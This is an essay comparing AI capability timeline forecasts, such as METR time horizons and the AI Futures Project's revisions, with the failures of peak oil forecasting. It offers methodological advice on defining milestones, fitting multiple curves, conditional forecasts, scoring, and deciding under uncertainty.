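Changing milestones make the forecasts harder to follow. The group emphasised a superhuman coder in April 2025, an automated coder in December and a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. It had reasons for each change and kept a continuous record for AGI, but readers who remember only the headlines will be comparing forecasts of different milestones. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This is sensible, but it gives the forecasters a ready explanation if 2027 passes without the predicted advances.

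AI forecasters also influence one another, as members of the peak oil movement did. In 2021 Lifland adjusted his forecast to allow for a bias towards short timelines among people interested in AI safety. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035. He recalls doing so at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, works at METR, whose estimate prompted the AI Futures Project's November revision. The project also helped write Epoch AI's review of the survey. When these forecasters agree, they are often relying on the same evidence and on each other.

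Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI itself, but some deadlines are close. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. If 2027 ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, that will count heavily against the AI Futures Project's November forecast but hardly at all against its January 2026 forecast.

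## What should AI forecasters do differently?

Peak oil forecasters often relied on a single curve, let it determine the upper limit, and issued new dates without checking the old ones. AI forecasters can avoid these habits with fairly little effort. They will still sometimes miss a change as large as the shale boom, but they can allow for one in their forecasts and state how large an allowance they made.

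### Settle the terms in advance

A forecast needs a precisely defined quantity and someone other than the forecaster to judge the result. Peak oil forecasters who wrote "oil" could later say they had meant conventional oil. The experts Tetlock studied used such defences mostly after their forecasts failed, so it is safer to write down the definition before making the forecast.

A forecast of AI time horizons has to specify the level of reliability, the set of tasks and the method used to fit the success curve. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the whole curve.

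A measure fixed in advance can stop being useful before the forecast comes due. In January 2026, METR more than doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. A measure can also become less representative. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies train their models on the kinds of task METR uses for commercial reasons, so progress on METR's chart may not carry over to other work. Forecasters should therefore name a second measure in case the first fails.

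The judge also needs access to the evidence. METR is an obvious choice, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check them. A forecast about what happens inside an AI company is safer if the public can see whether its criterion has been met.

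### Fit several curves and test them on hidden data

Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who studied technological forecasting, simulated data from known growth curves and tested whether the curve behind each dataset could be identified from the data. They concluded in 1998 that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Sandberg and colleagues think forecasters should have heeded this warning.

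Oil forecasters had met this problem by 1981, when a researcher named Wiorkowski fitted two flexible curves to American oil production and both matched the record almost equally well. One implied that the country would ultimately produce 445 billion barrels, and the other implied 235 billion.

In *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Brandt (2009) advises choosing which curves to test for scientific reasons before fitting any of them. Someone who tries many curves and reports only the best one will probably find a good fit by chance. Publishing the forecast date from every curve also shows readers how much the answer depends on the choice of curve.

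A forecaster who needs a single date can average the candidates. This has a mathematical advantage:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the forecasts

The variance measures how much the forecasts disagree and cannot be negative, so the average does at least as well as a typical forecast on this score. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasts share. Brandt lists seven forecasts from the 1950s of the peak in American oil production, most of them given as ranges. Their midpoints average about 1967, three years too early, while a typical midpoint missed by three and a half years. Averaging helped very little because six of the seven were early. AI forecasters who all extend METR's data could easily have the same problem.

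Hindcasts are a better test of a curve than its fit. Brandt describes economic models of oil supply that matched past production very closely but usually failed within a few years of the end of their data. A hindcast would probably have revealed this weakness. But the AI record is short. METR's series begins in 2019, and models trained to reason appeared only in 2024, so withholding the latest two years of data for a hindcast would remove nearly everything known about those models.

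### Look for ceilings outside the curve

Forecasters can rarely infer a ceiling from early data, so Sandberg and colleagues recommend estimating it from independent evidence. Brandt suggests estimating the limits of technology instead of predicting its development. For example, it is easier to estimate the largest share of a field's oil that any method could extract than to guess which methods companies will invent.

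AI forecasters can similarly estimate how much electricity and how many chips developers could obtain by 2030. These supplies limit the size of training runs but not what the resulting models can do. Anthropic showed this in 2026 by training very capable models with relatively little computing power.

Even limits that seem to come from physics can have exceptions. Some analysts argue that nobody will produce oil once extraction takes more energy than the oil contains, but Brandt points out that a producer might still use more than one unit of waste heat to obtain one unit of a more useful fuel.

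### Model the response, including to the forecast

Brandt criticizes many oil models for leaving out substitutes, which makes the models certain to underestimate the total supply of liquid fuel. Forecasters of AI inputs could make the same mistake by assuming that developers will not react to a shortage. Forecasters of rapid progress have to consider that investors may put in more money if the forecast looks right, and that governments may slow development.

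Publishing a forecast can cause such responses. Sandberg and colleagues argue that if a gloomy epidemic forecast leads people to prevent infections, it has succeeded even though it looks wrong afterwards. That is a sensible view of what forecasts are for, but forecasters could also use it to excuse almost any false alarm.

Separate forecasts with and without the response make the excuse harder to use. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall forecast is then

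0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

If the forecaster also defines a slowdown in advance, others can later tell which of the two conditional forecasts to score. This requires an extra guess about politics, for which there may be very little evidence.

### Leave probability for surprises in both directions

Brandt thinks forecasters cannot fix a failed model by adding whatever it left out, because any model must omit most of the world and simplify the rest. Even an observer in Illinois in 1915 who somehow foresaw the seismograph could not have worked out when it would raise oil output or by how much.

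AI forecasters currently have good reasons to allow for progress that is faster or slower than they expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. But *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the earlier acceleration came from developers quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing as pretraining. If that acceleration stops soon, it will have brought the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total.

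A simple way to allow for surprises is to give some probability to the model being wrong. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR then reported. If the forecasters had put a 20% chance on the model being badly wrong, and thought the speedup had even odds in that case, their forecast would have been

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13%

The 20% is a judgment, but past errors can guide it. A forecaster whose models have failed one time in three should use a larger number. If the number is too large, however, the forecast allows for every outcome, which makes it uninformative and impossible to prove wrong.

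### When will the time horizon reach a working month?

Forecasters could make METR's 2025 prediction about month-long software tasks more exact by asking when the 50% time horizon will reach 167 hours, or one working month.

In March 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and starting from those endpoints would take about 4.3 or 1.6 doublings, respectively.

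| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 105 days | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5–6 | 11 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 | 30 |

The central estimates are March 2027 and March 2028, and the full range runs from about September 2026 to September 2028. This range combines an interval for the starting point with two guesses about the rate, so it is not a 95% range for the date.

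In a rough hindcast, the method first underestimated recent progress and then overestimated it. At one doubling every 105 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the best model would have reached about 9 hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16. Restarting from 16 hours at the same rate gives about 80 hours by November, but by then the best public models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week.

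So the method predicted too little growth in one period and too much in the next. Over the whole 15 months it was nearly right, since growth from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours means a doubling about every 110 days. The March measurement may have been too high, or METR's newer tasks may be harder for their length. These comparisons are approximate, because METR changed its tasks in January and again by November. But they suggest starting from a trend line fitted to many models instead of from the latest record, which may be partly luck.

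A working month is about two doublings from November's 40 hours. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at the recent rate and in early 2028 at the earlier rate.

These dates assume the rate stays constant and that somebody can measure the result. The much longer tasks that METR added in November should help with measurement, but timing people on such tasks takes a lot of work. If METR asked three people to attempt each of 20 month-long tasks, the attempts would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. METR cannot save time by stringing short tasks together, because it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while a real month-long project usually involves other people.

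When the forecast's date arrives, it may therefore be impossible to tell whether the forecast was right. A forecaster could name a substitute test in advance, such as whether a public model can complete at least half of ten specified month-long software projects. Ten projects would give only a rough answer, but that would be better than arguing afterwards about how to extend METR's curve.

### Forecast the milestone and its consequences separately

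The ability to complete month-long software tasks does not make an AI transformative. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because its test tasks are much tidier than most paid work and come mainly from a few technical fields. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Recent evidence from real work also supports this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability. The chart implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

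That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The chart's figure is for the best models from any developer, and when Naam matched it to OpenAI's own models, the ratio fell to 33. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could succeed 80% of the time. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon on ordinary work.

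*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks that a computer can check, but METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Peak oil forecasters often went straight from predicting a peak to predicting a collapse. AI forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, a forecaster might give the working-month milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027, a fast takeoff a 40% chance if models reach it, and a transformed economy by 2030 a 50% chance if takeoff is fast. The chance of all three is 14%. To get the total chance of a transformed economy by 2030, the forecaster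 should then add the chance that it happens without a fast takeoff.

Other people can now disagree with a particular step, and they can check the first one within about a year. But getting that step right is weak evidence that the others are right, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the milestone may still be quite wrong about the economy.

### Score the old forecast first

In 1993 two analysts, Hammond and Mackay, fitted a lopsided bell curve to British oil production and predicted output of between 15 and 70 million tonnes in 2000. Actual output was more than 130 million. Brandt explains that the curve had followed a temporary fall in production caused by the Piper Alpha platform disaster. In 2001 Mackay and another co-author used the same model and described it as "well tested and tried", although their own paper included the production figures that contradicted the earlier forecast.

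Larger projects were not much better at checking their forecasts. In the 1980s, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum organised careful comparisons of economic models of oil supply, giving each model the same assumptions about growth and prices. Brandt found no later study of how accurate the forecasts had been.

Scoring works best when forecasts include probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Fithian used a set of proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

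Scoring takes time, and forecasters sometimes have urgent news. If the AI Futures Project had waited in November 2026 until it could explain its model's failure, it could have kept important information from readers. As a reasonable compromise, forecasters could publish the old forecast's score alongside the new forecast and say which errors they can't yet explain.

### Acting on an uncertain date

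Brandt thinks simple curves can at best predict the decade of an oil peak, and only for a given estimate of how much oil there is. Detailed models based on individual projects may work for three to five years if nothing unexpected happens. Rough forecasts can still be useful because many decisions do not need an exact date.

What matters more is how long preparation takes. Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to start preparing now or wait a year. Let p be the chance that the delay leaves it unprepared, D the damage that preparation would have prevented, and C the amount it saves by waiting. It should start now if

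p × D > C

Whether to prepare now depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives early, so a median date alone is not much help. If preparing too late would do 100 times as much damage as waiting would save, a 2% chance of being too late is enough to justify preparing now.

In the working-month example, both rates put the milestone less than two years away, so a government that needs two years to set up testing for such systems should start now. The dispute over doubling times matters more to an organisation that needs about ten months, because it is already late if the recent rate continues but can wait a few months if growth returns to the old rate.

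Some preparations are useful even when the forecast date is wrong. Peak oil believers who bought more efficient cars saved petrol anyway, and the emergency stocks that governments began building after the 1970s oil embargo helped in the 2026 crisis. Defences against AI-assisted hacking are similarly worth having on almost any timeline.

Other preparations are expensive mistakes if the event does not come when predicted. Some peak oil believers changed occupation. The crash programme that Hirsch and colleagues studied included plants for making liquid fuel from coal, which would have had to compete with shale oil and would have added to carbon emissions. People considering preparations that are hard to reverse should ask for much better evidence about the date, or do the reversible parts first.

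False precision hurt the peak oil movement. Deffeyes predicted that oil production would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005, which gave critics an easy failure to point to, while the much wider range from Sorrell and colleagues has held up better. Twenty years later, people still use the failed dates to dismiss warnings about other subjects, including AI.

Forecasters should publish the chance that an event will happen by each of several dates, and make their headline date no more precise than the evidence supports. "Probably in 2027 or 2028" is easier to defend than "June 2027". It will also attract less attention, which is a disadvantage for anyone trying to persuade a government to prepare.
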